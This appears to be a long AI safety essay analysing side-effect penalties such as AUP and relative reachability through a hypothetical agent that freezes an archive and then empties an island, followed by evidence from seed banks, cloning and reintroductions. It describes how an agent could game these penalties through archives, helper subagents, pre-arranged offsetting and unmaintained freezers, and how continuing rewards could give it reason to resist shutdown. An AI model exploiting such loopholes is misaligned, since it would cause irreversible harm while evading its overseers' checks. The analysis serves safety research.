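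Finer descriptions allow goals like the tortoise's, but someone still has to decide which goals belong in the auxiliary set. A set that tracked every animal, plant and stone would give almost any action a large penalty, which was Armstrong's objection to counting every difference in the bucket of water. Lindner and colleagues call the choice of values an open problem and give the example of a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. An agent running the plant would choose a reaction that produced a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produced a larger amount of harmless waste. If the auxiliary set ignored wildlife, the penalty could likewise be lower for emptying the island than for a gentler plan that used more fuel.

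In a large environment, designers may not know what their auxiliary rewards track. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. Random rewards over these states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. Compared with an agent with no penalty, AUP at its default settings earned 98% of the task reward and caused just over half the side effects. This was a good result for a reward that nobody had designed, though it could not be explained very well. Sets of four or eight such rewards did worse, which surprised the researchers because larger sets had helped in the gridworlds.

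A number like that would be hard to rely on to protect an island, because it might track the colour of the sea rather than the seabird colonies.

### Two replies from the AUP side

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, Turner objected to the whole framing. Turner wrote that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility" and that debates about molecules miss the point, which is that the agent should not take away people's power, so they can still get it to do what they want. Turner expected an AUP agent to walk around the bucket in that example, since kicking it would disturb the agent's ability to pursue most goals.

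This is a fair account of what AUP is for. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), expresses a similar hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals should also stay able to pursue the correct one, whatever that is. One chapter recasts the problem as a game in which the agent learns its real objective only later and must do well on average over the objectives it might receive.

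On the island, though, people can keep power over the agent and still lose power over the ecosystem. Suppose the agent empties the island and then obeys every instruction. People can switch it off, or tell it that they wanted the animals alive after all, but they can get the ecosystem back only if rebuilding works. *Conservative Agency* opens with this kind of problem, in which a factory robot breaks expensive equipment and correcting its reward function afterwards does not undo the damage. In Turner's later game, an agent that trusts its archive would expect to do fairly well even if the real objective turned out to be a living island. So a forecast of reversal still lowers AUP's penalty, even though literal reversibility may not be AUP's purpose.

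If designers measured power directly, neither the archive nor the animals would affect the penalty much. One of Turner's suggestions is an auxiliary reward that equals 1 whenever the agent is switched on. Clearing an island hardly changes an agent's chance of staying on, so the penalty would be close to zero with or without a backup.

Turner added that when an agent cannot fully observe its environment, AUP uses rewards over the agent's sensor readings, which avoids arguments about molecules. This widens the loophole somewhat. If a rebuilt island produces the same camera images and sound recordings as the old one, every such reward is the same for both.

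Michael Cohen argued in the same thread that AUP should protect things according to how hard they are to recreate, and this holds exactly in the worked example. Fifty years of waiting and a one-in-ten chance of failure remove 66 of the 250 units, and the penalty counts those 66. If rebuilding took 200 years, the penalty would be about 0.40. The argument works as long as the agent correctly estimates how hard rebuilding is, and Cohen was "very unsure" that AUP would behave as intuition suggests.

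The second half of Cohen's argument fits the island less well. He wrote that fewer goals depend on a salt mixture if it is less economically useful, so AUP should protect it less, and he thought this matched intuition too. It does for salt water, but a remote island with no fishery and no tourists is also of little use for most goals, so an agent would incur only a small penalty for emptying it, even without an archive. Cohen also suggested that the particular atoms don't matter for most goals. The same is probably true of particular animals, so replacements would mostly be adequate for a broad set of goals.

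### Penalizing gains in the agent's own goal

Turner later proposed a version that drops the auxiliary set. The agent's own task reward takes its place, and only gains count:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\ 0\right)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

*V*ᴿ(*s*) is the most task reward the agent could collect from state *s* onward. *s*ₐ is the state after the action, and *s*_∅ is the state after doing nothing. The denominator is the reward the agent gives up by waiting one step. Reward earned at the moment of acting does not count, so the agent can complete its task without penalty as long as this does not increase the reward it could earn afterwards.

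The reasoning is that an agent seizes power to serve its own goal. If the penalty uses a separate auxiliary reward, a clever agent might find a plan that makes it far more able to pursue its own goal without changing the auxiliary value. If the penalty instead measures the agent's ability to pursue its own goal, any such gain changes the measured value.

Suppose the island agent earns a single reward of 1 when the animals' suffering ends. Once it empties the island, it has no more reward to earn. Its ability to collect task reward has fallen, but the formula ignores decreases, so the penalty is zero. If the agent instead earned its reward every year, emptying the island might count as a gain, depending on exactly when each year's reward arrives. Whether anyone could rebuild the ecosystem makes no difference in either case.

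Destroying the ecosystem never raised this penalty, so an archive can't lower it. The penalty would rise if clearing the island gave the agent something useful for its task, such as land for a power plant. That fits a penalty meant to stop AI systems from taking control, but designers who adopt this version need something else to protect wildlife.

### AUP in 2026

Recent papers mostly cite AUP as a precedent, and several point out that it measures the agent's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) had already contrasted penalties on changes to an agent's own abilities with methods that account for effects on other agents. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead prioritizes a limit on harm to the recipient of care over the agent's other aims. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) aims to preserve a supervisor's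 ability to intervene across a group of agents. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective based on human power, averaged over many goals that people might have.

On the island, the choice of whose options to protect makes a large difference. People who trust the archive might feel they have lost little, but the animals have lost every option they had, and the archive doesn't give any back to them.

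For agents built on language models, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing how agents behave, or have added guards outside the model that restrict or block risky actions. The closest thing to a working descendant of AUP is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, in which Overman and Bayati adapt the penalty for supervising AI agents. Their system picks the action with the highest value of

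$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action and *a*₀ is a cautious default action. The sum still measures deviation from a baseline, and it still counts changes in both directions. But each *q*ᵢ can now be any score that an overseer gives, such as a smaller language model's rating of how suspicious a piece of code looks. The scaling term is gone, because the weight λₜ adjusts itself. It rises after a bad outcome and drifts down after good ones, which holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target the designer sets. In tests on coding tasks and text adventures, the measured rates came close to those targets.

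The overseer in this system therefore doesn't have to consider what the agent could still achieve, which is what AUP measures. It can rate "archive, then empty" by what happens to the animals, and a poor rating would then stand regardless of what is in the freezer. The loophole would return if the overseer instead judged whether the loss is permanent and accepted the agent's forecast of 0.9.

Overman and Bayati keep the original test in one experiment, a gridworld where an agent crosses cells inhabited by eight species. Each species has its own auxiliary reward, equal to minus the number of its members in the cell the agent enters, and the overseers' scores are the attainable values of these rewards. An island with no animals would earn the best possible score on all eight rewards, since the agent could no longer harm anything there, even though tracking species separately seems to remedy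 dilution. The penalty would register the emptying of the island only because it counts gains.

The self-adjusting weight is also poorly suited to a single irreversible act. It adjusts in response to bad outcomes after they happen, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Someone must also first recognize the bad outcome. If designers count emptying an island as a loss only once rebuilding has failed, the signal arrives 50 years late. The paper's guarantee covers delayed signals, but the total loss it allows grows by one for every step of delay. With one decision a year, it would allow up to 50 more such losses.

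## Who would carry out the restoration, and what if they never do?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent could do if it tried, so a frozen archive lowers the penalty for emptying the island even if no one ever uses the archive to rebuild it.

### What the agent could do

Both formulas measure what the agent could do rather than what it will do, because they assume the best policy for reaching a state or earning an auxiliary reward. The credit for the archive assumes that the agent spends 50 years doing nothing but rebuilding, although its task doesn't call for this.

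The cost of the work doesn't count either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability includes the time it takes to get to a state but not any reward the agent would lose on the way, and they suggest adding a term for such losses. Without one, a rebuild that nobody would pay for earns as much credit as a free one. AUP has a similar problem. Suppose an agent empties ten islands and has only enough money to rebuild one. If each island has its own auxiliary reward, all ten count as restorable, because each value is calculated as if the agent spent the whole budget on that island. Relative reachability handles this case better because the agent can no longer reach a state in which all ten are intact.

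Undiscounted relative reachability, measured against the original intact island, gives the agent a reason to leave the archive unused. An agent that has emptied the island and kept the archive has a deviation of (1 − *p*)/2, or 0.05 when *p* is 0.9. A successful attempt to rebuild lowers the deviation to 0, but a failed one leaves no archive and raises it to 0.75, so the expected deviation after an attempt is 0.75(1 − *p*), or 0.075. Trying therefore raises the expected deviation for every *p* below 1. This result depends on the one-attempt rule, and a discount factor of 0.99 a year reverses it, because the deviation is then 0.227 with the archive in storage and an expected 0.074 after the attempt.

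### When the freezers fail

Suppose a stored archive has a 2% chance each year of becoming useless because a freezer breaks or someone stops paying for the electricity. Whether this risk affects the penalty depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | When the penalty counts the failure | Does the agent have a reason to maintain the archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, or inaction from the start | Every year after it happens | Yes |
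| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Never | No |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | In advance, when the agent empties the island | Not once the island is empty |

With either baseline in the first row, the comparison is still with an intact island. The discounted deviation rises from 0.227 to 0.743 when the archive fails and stays there.

With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent is not penalized when the freezers fail. Once the island is empty, doing nothing includes letting the freezers fail, so an agent that does nothing matches its baseline exactly. Deleting the archive would incur a penalty of 0.67 under the AUP settings used earlier, or a deviation of 0.52 under discounted relative reachability, whereas leaving the electricity bill unpaid incurs no penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020)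 explains that a baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Here it filters out a freezer failure that matters only because the agent emptied the island.

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects like this one. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value of a state with a weighted average over the forecast:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V\left(s^{(k)}\right)$$

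Here *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after *k* further years in which the agent does nothing, and *V* is the reachability of some target state or the attainable value of some auxiliary reward. If the archive fails with probability *f* each year, it still works after *k* years with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The share of the original credit that remains is therefore

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}(1-f)^{k} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-f)}$$

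With γ at 0.99 and *f* at 0.02, this is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34, so the archive gets about a third of its former credit. The fraction is this low because half of all such archives would fail within about 35 years, while the weighted average extends roughly a century ahead.

The relative reachability penalty for emptying the island rises from 0.227 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 without an archive. This large improvement may not change the agent's decision. In the earlier example, emptying the island earned 10 extra units and β was about 16. Multiplied by β, the penalty is now about 9.2, so the agent still gains slightly if it loses little by spending a year archiving. A failure rate a little above 3% would deter it.

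The discount factor matters a great deal here too. The table gives the share of the archive's credit that survives the rollout.

| Discount factor per year | 0.5% yearly failure | 2% yearly failure | 10% yearly failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 34% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 72% | 34% |

Discounting the future heavily increases the penalty for a slow rebuild, but it also makes the rollout less sensitive to slow decay. A designer could set the two discount factors separately, with a low one for reachability and a high one for the rollout.

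Turner's 2019 version of AUP compares the two forecasts at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses whatever happens after that step. With a 2% annual failure rate, the archive would keep 82% of its credit if the comparison were made ten years ahead, and 36% if it were made 50 years ahead. Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window as an unsolved problem with this kind of baseline.

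Rollouts are stricter when the agent runs the freezers itself. They forecast what happens if the agent does nothing, which has the same effect as switching it off. Freezers that need the agent's daily attention therefore fail in the first year of the forecast, and the archive keeps about 1% of its credit. An archive in a well-funded public facility could keep nearly all of its credit.

However, the rollout doesn't specify who does the rebuilding. At every point in the forecast, *V* is calculated as if the agent will come back on and rebuild as well as it can. If someone switches the agent off for good, a perfectly preserved archive still earns full credit, even though the rebuild will never happen unless somebody else can do it. The forecast also depends on the agent's own estimate of *f*, which could be as wrong as its estimate of *p*.

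### Stopping halfway

In 2018 Turner listed criteria for judging impact measures. Turner no longer endorses grading measures that way, but two of the criteria describe the archive problem well.

Shutdown safety requires that a measure penalize any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. People may want to stop an agent at any time, and a plan that is safe only when complete can also go wrong if a single step fails. Turner compared this to juggling bombs, which is harmless only as long as the juggler is good at it. "Archive, empty, rebuild" is such a plan, because stopping the agent after the second step leaves an empty island.

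Turner thought AUP met this criterion, since its penalty compares worlds in which the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time. This comparison works for a half-built machine that explodes when nobody attends to it. It works less well for the island, where the harm happens before the agent stops, and the penalty is low only because the agent could start again.

The other criterion rules out offsetting, including the "ex ante offsetting" that an agent arranges in advance. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase might first build a machine that, at the press of a button, saves the vase and then puts it back in danger. Turner thought that allowing this freely would bring all the problems of ordinary offsetting, with the agent only having to prepare a little more, but saw no clean way to separate it from normal planning. Turner suggested that limiting the amount of ex ante offsetting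 might be enough.

Turner's machine actually undoes the effect. An archive is easier to provide because it only has to make undoing the effect possible, and it lowers the agent's penalty whether or not anyone ever takes the samples out of the freezer.

### Good and bad offsetting

The standard example of bad offsetting is an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so with the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. The penalty caused this behaviour in the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, where an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the task and one with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0.

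The stepwise baseline fixed this by penalizing each change only once, when it happens. But it also removes the incentive for good offsetting, which is why Krakovna had turned against it by 2020. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

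Krakovna adds a case in which an agent accelerates towards a red light. After that, the default is to continue at the same speed, and the agent has no reason to brake. On AXRP, Filan described a nuclear power plant that will start to harm its surroundings unless the agent finishes the job by adding safety features. Krakovna agreed that this was equivalent to the door example.

With rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the freezers' expected failure when it empties the island, and has no reason to maintain them afterwards. AUP can discourage maintenance, because it counts gains as well as losses. Suppose a freezer has a 50% chance of failing this year and the only auxiliary reward is for an intact ecosystem. Repairing the freezer doubles the attainable value compared with doing nothing, so the repair incurs a penalty of 0.67, the same as for emptying the island with no archive. Relative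 reachability ignores gains, so it neither penalizes nor rewards the repair.

### Which kind is a promise to rebuild?

According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. An agent that opens a door to get to the store should close it afterward, since opening it was only a means of getting there, but an agent whose task is to take a vase off a belt should leave it off.

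The island is hard to classify. If the objective is a living island whose animals suffer less, emptying it was at most an intermediate step, and the agent ought to rebuild. But if the objective is only that no wild animal suffers there, rebuilding would undo the task, as putting the vase back on the belt would, because it would bring back animals that starve and fall ill.

What the agent does depends on how the designer gives the reward. If the agent receives the whole reward when the suffering ends, and the penalty is discounted and uses a baseline that still contains the living island, the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then start rebuilding. Krakovna's remedy for bad offsetting is to reward every state in which the task remains done. On the island, the agent would then receive a reward for each year without suffering, and rebuilding would end those rewards. The archive would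 still lower the penalty, but the agent would have a reason never to use it.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Lindner and colleagues call offsetting unsolved and conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

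Krakovna was also unsure which baseline to use. On AXRP, she said that the inaction baseline compares the agent with a world that grows less relevant the longer the agent runs, and she mentioned restarting the comparison after each completed subtask. A version suggested in the discussion of her post restarts it whenever the agent earns a reward. In the island example, this would bring back the original problem. If the reward arrives when the island is empty, the empty island becomes the new starting point, and the agent isn't penalized for any later failure of the archive.

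The agent could do damage even by keeping its promise. Naiff and Goel note that reversing a change made long ago may cause severe harm if people or other agents have made decisions that depend on it. For example, people might have built a town on the island in the fifty years since the clearance.

### The future-tasks method

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* offers the best argument for measuring what the agent could do. On this view, side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, breaking a vase is bad because somebody may want to put flowers in it.

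The method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. To calculate it, the agent imagines two copies of itself working on the same future task. One starts from the agent's actual state. The other, called the reference agent, starts from where the agent would be if it had followed the baseline from the beginning. The reward arrives only when both have reached the goal:

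$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of steps each copy needs to complete task *i*. Waiting for the slower copy removes any incentive to save things that would have been lost anyway. If the sushi gets eaten in the baseline world, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by rescuing it. In deterministic environments, the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

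In the gridworld tests, the exact version of the method avoided every side effect and did not interfere with the sushi. A neural network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest test, an agent collecting three coins could push three boxes into places it couldn't move them from. The approximation caused about one side effect per episode in this test, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

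On the island, one possible future task is "have an intact ecosystem here". The reference agent has already completed it, and the real agent could complete it in 50 years with probability 0.9, so the archive earns the usual credit. If emptying the island ends the agent's task, the method calculates that credit once, on that day, so the archive's later decay doesn't affect it. If the agent keeps running, the credit is spread over the following years and shrinks when the archive fails, which gives the agent a reason to maintain the freezers.

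The argument from future tasks is reasonable when people can ask for something back and the agent is there to respond. It is weaker for an ecosystem, because the agent may be gone in 50 years, people may not want to pay, and the animals can't assign anyone a task. On AXRP, Krakovna said that side effects wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment with no future tasks. By the same logic, emptying the island would be harmless if nobody would ever want anything from it again.

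### When another machine would do the rebuilding

Armstrong's argument about helper machines starts from the same difference between what an agent can do and what happens. A penalty based on what the agent could do stops constraining it if a second agent acts in its place, because the second agent's actions need not change the first agent's measured ability. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses cash as an example. If a penalty depended on how much money a person could hold, they could spend everything in their wallet without penalty as long as they kept a bank card, since they could always withdraw more.

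Armstrong concluded that helpers undermine AUP more than relative reachability, because they let an agent avoid penalties for gaining abilities but not for losing them. An archive lowers the penalties for losses, so it undermines relative reachability as well.

Turner replied mainly by pointing to the version of AUP that measures the agent's ability to pursue its own goal. An agent that used a helper to hold that measure down would also limit its own success, so Turner saw little reason for it to build one. Armstrong answered that an agent could still game the measure by restricting its own future actions, and Turner largely agreed. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, another reader argued that people use complicated rules to assign responsibility, as when a couple's young son breaks a vase, and that a simple penalty would not be robust without something similar. Turner called responsibility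 a red herring and pointed to evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. But that evidence comes from a game with no archives, and on the island it matters who is supposed to do the rebuilding.

Suppose the agent leaves behind an automated restoration plant that will rebuild the island when ordered to. The agent could send the order at any time, so its measured ability to restore the island stays high even if it never does. This is like the bank card example, though the agent might have built the plant in good faith.

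If the plant instead started by itself, an inaction rollout would include a rebuilt island without any help from the agent, assuming that the plant works. An agent with a yearly reward for the absence of suffering would have a reason to switch the plant off, but both penalties would apply because that is an action. If the plant needs an order to start, an agent that never sends one incurs no penalty under a stepwise baseline, because it has not acted.

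## What can be rebuilt from a genome bank or an ecosystem record?

People have regrown a large crop collection from frozen seeds and cloned a few mammals from frozen cells, but no one is known to have rebuilt a whole ecosystem from an archive. The island agent's forecast of a 0.9 chance of success in 50 years assumes that people can turn samples into animals, animals into lasting populations, and populations into a working island, and each step requires more than the frozen samples.

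| To obtain | An archive can supply | Someone must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A cell with the right genome | The DNA sequence | A living cell from a close relative, and a way to make every edit |
| A plant | Seeds | Soil, water and often pollinators |
| A live mammal | Frozen body cells, eggs or sperm | A surrogate mother, gut microbes, and eggs if none are in storage |
| A breeding population | Cells from many animals of both sexes | Many surrogates, and somewhere safe to live |
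| Learned behaviour | Recordings and field notes | Animals to learn from |
| A community of species | A survey of what lived where | Food and partners for each species, in a workable order |
| Soils and natural cycles | Soil samples and measurements | Living things that make soil, and time |

### From a sequence to an animal

A genome sequence records the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. To produce an animal from it, someone has to write that sequence into the DNA of a living cell. Caplan (2025), in *Should scientists be allowed to bring distant human ancestors back to life?*, describes the usual method for an extinct species. Scientists compare its genome with that of a close living relative and edit the relative's DNA to match the traits they consider characteristic of the extinct species. They then clone the edited cell and place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother.

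Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, used this method to make the animals it announced in 2025 as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company started with grey wolf cells. According to *Colossal Disinformation*, by Lynch, an evolutionary biologist at the University at Buffalo, it made 20 edits in 14 genes, and 15 of those edits copied dire wolf variants. Lynch openly criticizes the company, but the count of edits comes from its own press release. A wolf genome has nearly 2.5 billion letters, and the two species differ at millions of them. Lynch and other outside biologists concluded that the animals are genetically modified grey wolves, which Colossal's chief executive disputes.

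Copying more of the dire wolf sequence would not have been straightforward. Colossal inferred that dire wolves had pale coats because of variants in three pigment genes. Variation in those genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind, so the company instead disabled two other genes, a change known to lighten a grey wolf's coat safely. A variant that worked in the original animal may do harm in a relative's genome, and Caplan warns that many edits could interact unpredictably.

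The dire wolf is harder to recover than the island's species would be because its DNA had been breaking down for thousands of years. The island agent could sequence living animals and get nearly complete genomes. It would still need a close relative for every species and a way to make perhaps millions of edits without a serious mistake. If it also froze living cells, it could skip the editing.

### Seeds that came back

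The clearest success with a biological archive involves crops. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a seed bank near Aleppo, Syria. ICARDA reports sending copies of 116,476 accessions (distinct seed samples) to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault between 2008 and 2014. That was about four-fifths of the collection. The vault stores seeds at −18 °C inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. The civil war drove the last staff out of the Syrian seed bank in 2014.

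ICARDA withdrew its seeds in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and regrew them in Lebanon and Morocco, growing more than 30,000 samples a year from 2016. By September 2020 it had returned about 81,000 fresh copies to the vault. In Crop Trust's *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault*, a member of ICARDA's staff concludes that the seeds "kept viable perfectly". But the test was fairly short, since no sample had been in the vault for more than 11 years.

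A stored seed is unusually complete. It holds a living embryo and its first food supply, so it needs no surrogate. Even so, ICARDA's work took new seed banks in two countries, irrigated fields, and more than ten years of funding. Some species can't fertilise themselves, so ICARDA grew them in 200 netted cages with bumblebees to pollinate them. Staff expected some of the regrowing to continue until 2030 or later.

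The seeds also needed care before the disaster. In Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020), the researcher Ola Westengen says the vault is not a time capsule, because every seed bank has to keep growing its samples to produce fresh seed. A mistake in drying or sealing a sample may show up only years later, when somebody tries to germinate the seeds. Long power cuts have probably damaged the seeds left behind at the original bank near Aleppo, a real case of the freezer failure in the island model.

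ICARDA recovered a seed collection. Most of these plants grow in fields that farmers plough, water and weed, so people already know how to provide the conditions they need. Restoring a wild meadow would also require its fungi, grazers and insects, which ICARDA didn't have to supply for its project to succeed.

### Frozen cells and borrowed mothers

To clone a mammal, researchers remove the nucleus from an egg and fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If the fused cell starts to divide, they transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. The body cell can come from a freezer, but researchers normally also need a fresh egg and a living surrogate.

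The bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, was a wild goat from the mountains between France and Spain. In 1999 researchers froze skin cells from the last known bucardo, a female who died the next year. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (Folch et al., 2009) describes two attempts to clone her.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Embryos made | 439 |
| Embryos transferred | 208 |
| Surrogate mothers | 57 |
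| Pregnancies | 7 |
| Live births | 1 |
| Clones that survived their first day | 0 |

The cloned bucardo had defective lungs and died within minutes of birth. Marcos (2009), in *La clonación para multiplicar animales desaparecidos es el último recurso*, dates the birth to July 2003 and interviews José Folch, the project's coordinator, who calls cloning a last resort. Domestic goats supplied the eggs, and the surrogates were either Spanish ibex, the same species as the bucardo, or ibex-goat crosses. More than 20 years later, there is still no living bucardo. Even if the clone had lived, she would have had no mate, because the archive contained cells from only one female.

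Black-footed ferrets have done much better. They nearly died out in the 1980s, and apart from clones and their young, every one alive in 2024 descended from seven animals. The San Diego Zoo had kept frozen tissue from an eighth, a female named Willa, since 1988. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) announced two clones of Willa in April, Noreen and Antonia, in addition to an earlier one, Elizabeth Ann. That November, the Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024) reported that Antonia had mated with an ordinary male and given birth to three kits. One died soon afterwards and two were healthy.

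Cells can yield a fertile animal after about 35 years in a freezer, which is evidence in the island agent's favour. One animal's tissue produced several clones, which suggests that the model's one-attempt rule is too strict. But repeated attempts help only if the failures have different causes. If a species has no suitable surrogate, every attempt will fail.

Antonia also had a living species to join, which provided her mate, and her keepers knew how to look after ferrets from decades of captive breeding. The cloning was meant to add Willa's genes to that population, and Willa's samples contain about three times as much genetic diversity as the population does. If an agent had removed every member of a species, a clone would have no such population to join.

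The northern white rhino is closer to that situation. According to BioRescue, the project trying to save it, the last two animals are both female. The project fertilises eggs in the laboratory with frozen sperm and transfers the embryos to southern white rhinos. Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left* (2026) reports 39 embryos and six transfers by April 2026, with no lasting pregnancy.

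Six failures don't prove much about the true success rate, which could be anywhere from zero to fairly high. Even if each transfer had a 39% chance of success, six in a row would fail about one time in twenty. But these attempts had advantages that the island agent would lack. Fatu, one of the two surviving females, supplied all the recently collected eggs, and surrogates from a closely related subspecies were available. The agent would have to collect and freeze eggs from every species before the clearance, and many species on the island might have no relative elsewhere that could carry their young.

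Lynch accepts the bucardo and rhino methods as genuine ways to continue a lineage because they use the animals' own preserved cells. He objects to Colossal calling an edited relative by the extinct animal's name. An archive of frozen cells therefore deserves more credit than one that holds only sequences.

### Enough animals to breed

A clone is one animal, and clones of the same animal are as closely related as identical twins. A population that starts from too few founders becomes inbred, which can cause poor health and infertility.

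Colossal's project is still at this stage. In December 2026 it announced two more pups, bringing the total to five. According to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026), the first three came from the cells of one grey wolf and the new pair from another. The company's chief animal officer said DNA from 50 wolves would be ideal, though some captive breeding programmes began with 10 or 12 animals.

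The five can't breed with each other either. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) reports that all are male, and that Colossal plans to engineer fertile females next. One of the first three, Khaleesi, looks female but has male chromosomes and no working ovaries, which surprised the company's scientists. Colossal keeps the animals on a guarded reserve and has no plan to release any of them.

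The island agent could avoid the founder problem by freezing cells from, say, 50 animals of each species. It would have to do this before the clearance, when collecting the cells is easy. But with 100 animal species, it would later have to raise 5,000 founders, each of which may need several surrogates. The bucardo team used 57 surrogates for one birth. Even with only five surrogates per healthy founder, the agent would have to match an embryo with a suitable surrogate 25,000 times.

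### Survival outside

Successful captive breeding does not guarantee that a reintroduced population will survive. In 2016, wildlife managers released captive-bred black-footed ferrets in the hills near Meeteetse, Wyoming, where people had rescued the last wild ones. Koshmrl (2026), in *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*, reports that plague cut the population to one confirmed animal by 2020. Managers released more, including 18 in 2022, but plague struck again in 2023. In August 2026, surveyors searched up to 5,000 acres for about 200 hours and found none. Drought probably contributed to the decline, and the surveyors may have missed a few animals.

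Reintroduction results vary by place. In *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere* (2026), Koshmrl describes Shirley Basin, another Wyoming site, as a rare relative success. The Colorado Sun reports that a few hundred reintroduced ferrets are still alive in North America and that prairie dogs make up 90% of a ferret's diet. Restoring ferrets therefore mostly means restoring prairie dogs and protecting both species from plague.

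These releases used living animals of the right species, raised by people with decades of practice. The presenter of a Mongabay podcast cites a 2014 finding that fewer than half of animal reintroductions succeed. His guest Dieter Hochuli, an ecologist at the University of Sydney, gives two reasons for failure that matter for an archive: the original threat is often still there, and animals from captivity may not know how to avoid predators.

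The first reason applies less to the island. The animals disappeared because the agent removed them, and an agent that has decided to rebuild is no longer a threat. This is a fair argument for a higher forecast than one based on the ferrets, provided no rats, diseases or farms have arrived since.

The second reason applies fully here. Hochuli mentions captive-bred birds that don't reproduce the songs of their wild relatives. An archive could include recordings of every song, but a recording does not show a young bird when to sing or respond to its mistakes. After a complete clearance, the first generation would have no experienced adults to copy. Foster parents from other species, or human keepers, might make up for some of this loss. Colossal bottle-fed its first pups and then stepped back so they could live as a pack, but nobody knows how closely their pack resembles a dire wolf pack.

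A living backup avoids most of these difficulties. Terra Daily's *Rhino return to Zim park 30 years after poaching evacuation* reports that in June 2026 a national park in Zimbabwe brought back 17 black rhinos, descendants of animals moved out in the 1990s after poachers had cut the park's population from an estimated 250 to 16. Because the species kept breeding elsewhere, nobody had to clone a rhino or guess how its mother would have raised it. It is too early to know whether the new herd will last. The island agent's forecast would be much easier to defend if it moved some of the animals to a reserve before clearing the island, but its task was to end the animals' suffering, and those in the reserve would presumably go on suffering.

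### Putting the species together

An ecosystem needs its species at roughly the same time, but some have to arrive before others. A predator starves without prey, and prey without predators may strip the plants that everything else needs. Hochuli says that ecologists don't know how abundant the thylacine, an extinct Australian predator, was or whether it controlled the numbers of its prey, so nobody can tell what its return would do. A thorough survey of the island before the clearance would show how abundant each species was. Whether one species controls another is harder to observe, because it usually becomes clear only when somebody removes one of them.

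The number of species also makes a high forecast difficult to justify. Suppose the island has 100 animal species, each has the same chance *q* of returning, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all of them return is

$$p = q^{100}$$

For *p* to be 0.9, *q* must be about 0.999. With *q* at 0.99, the chance of a complete set is 0.37. With *q* at 0.9, it is less than one in 30,000, but the chance of success rises to 58% if 90 of the 100 species are enough.

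Assuming independence is convenient, but it can make the estimate too low or too high. A cloning method that works for one seabird probably works for its relatives, which makes a full set more likely than the formula suggests. But if the one insect that pollinates a shrub fails to return, the shrub and whatever eats its fruit may fail too.

According to Hochuli, people who restore mined, logged or farmed land have been moving away from recreating the historical ecosystem and towards creating one that functions now. An agent that adopted their standard could report that it had successfully restored an island even if the island's species differed from the original ones.

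### How well damaged ecosystems recover

Ecologists have measured recovery at thousands of damaged sites. None of these sites started from an archive, and most kept some of their soil, seeds and animals or had intact habitat nearby, so they had more to recover from than an emptied island would.

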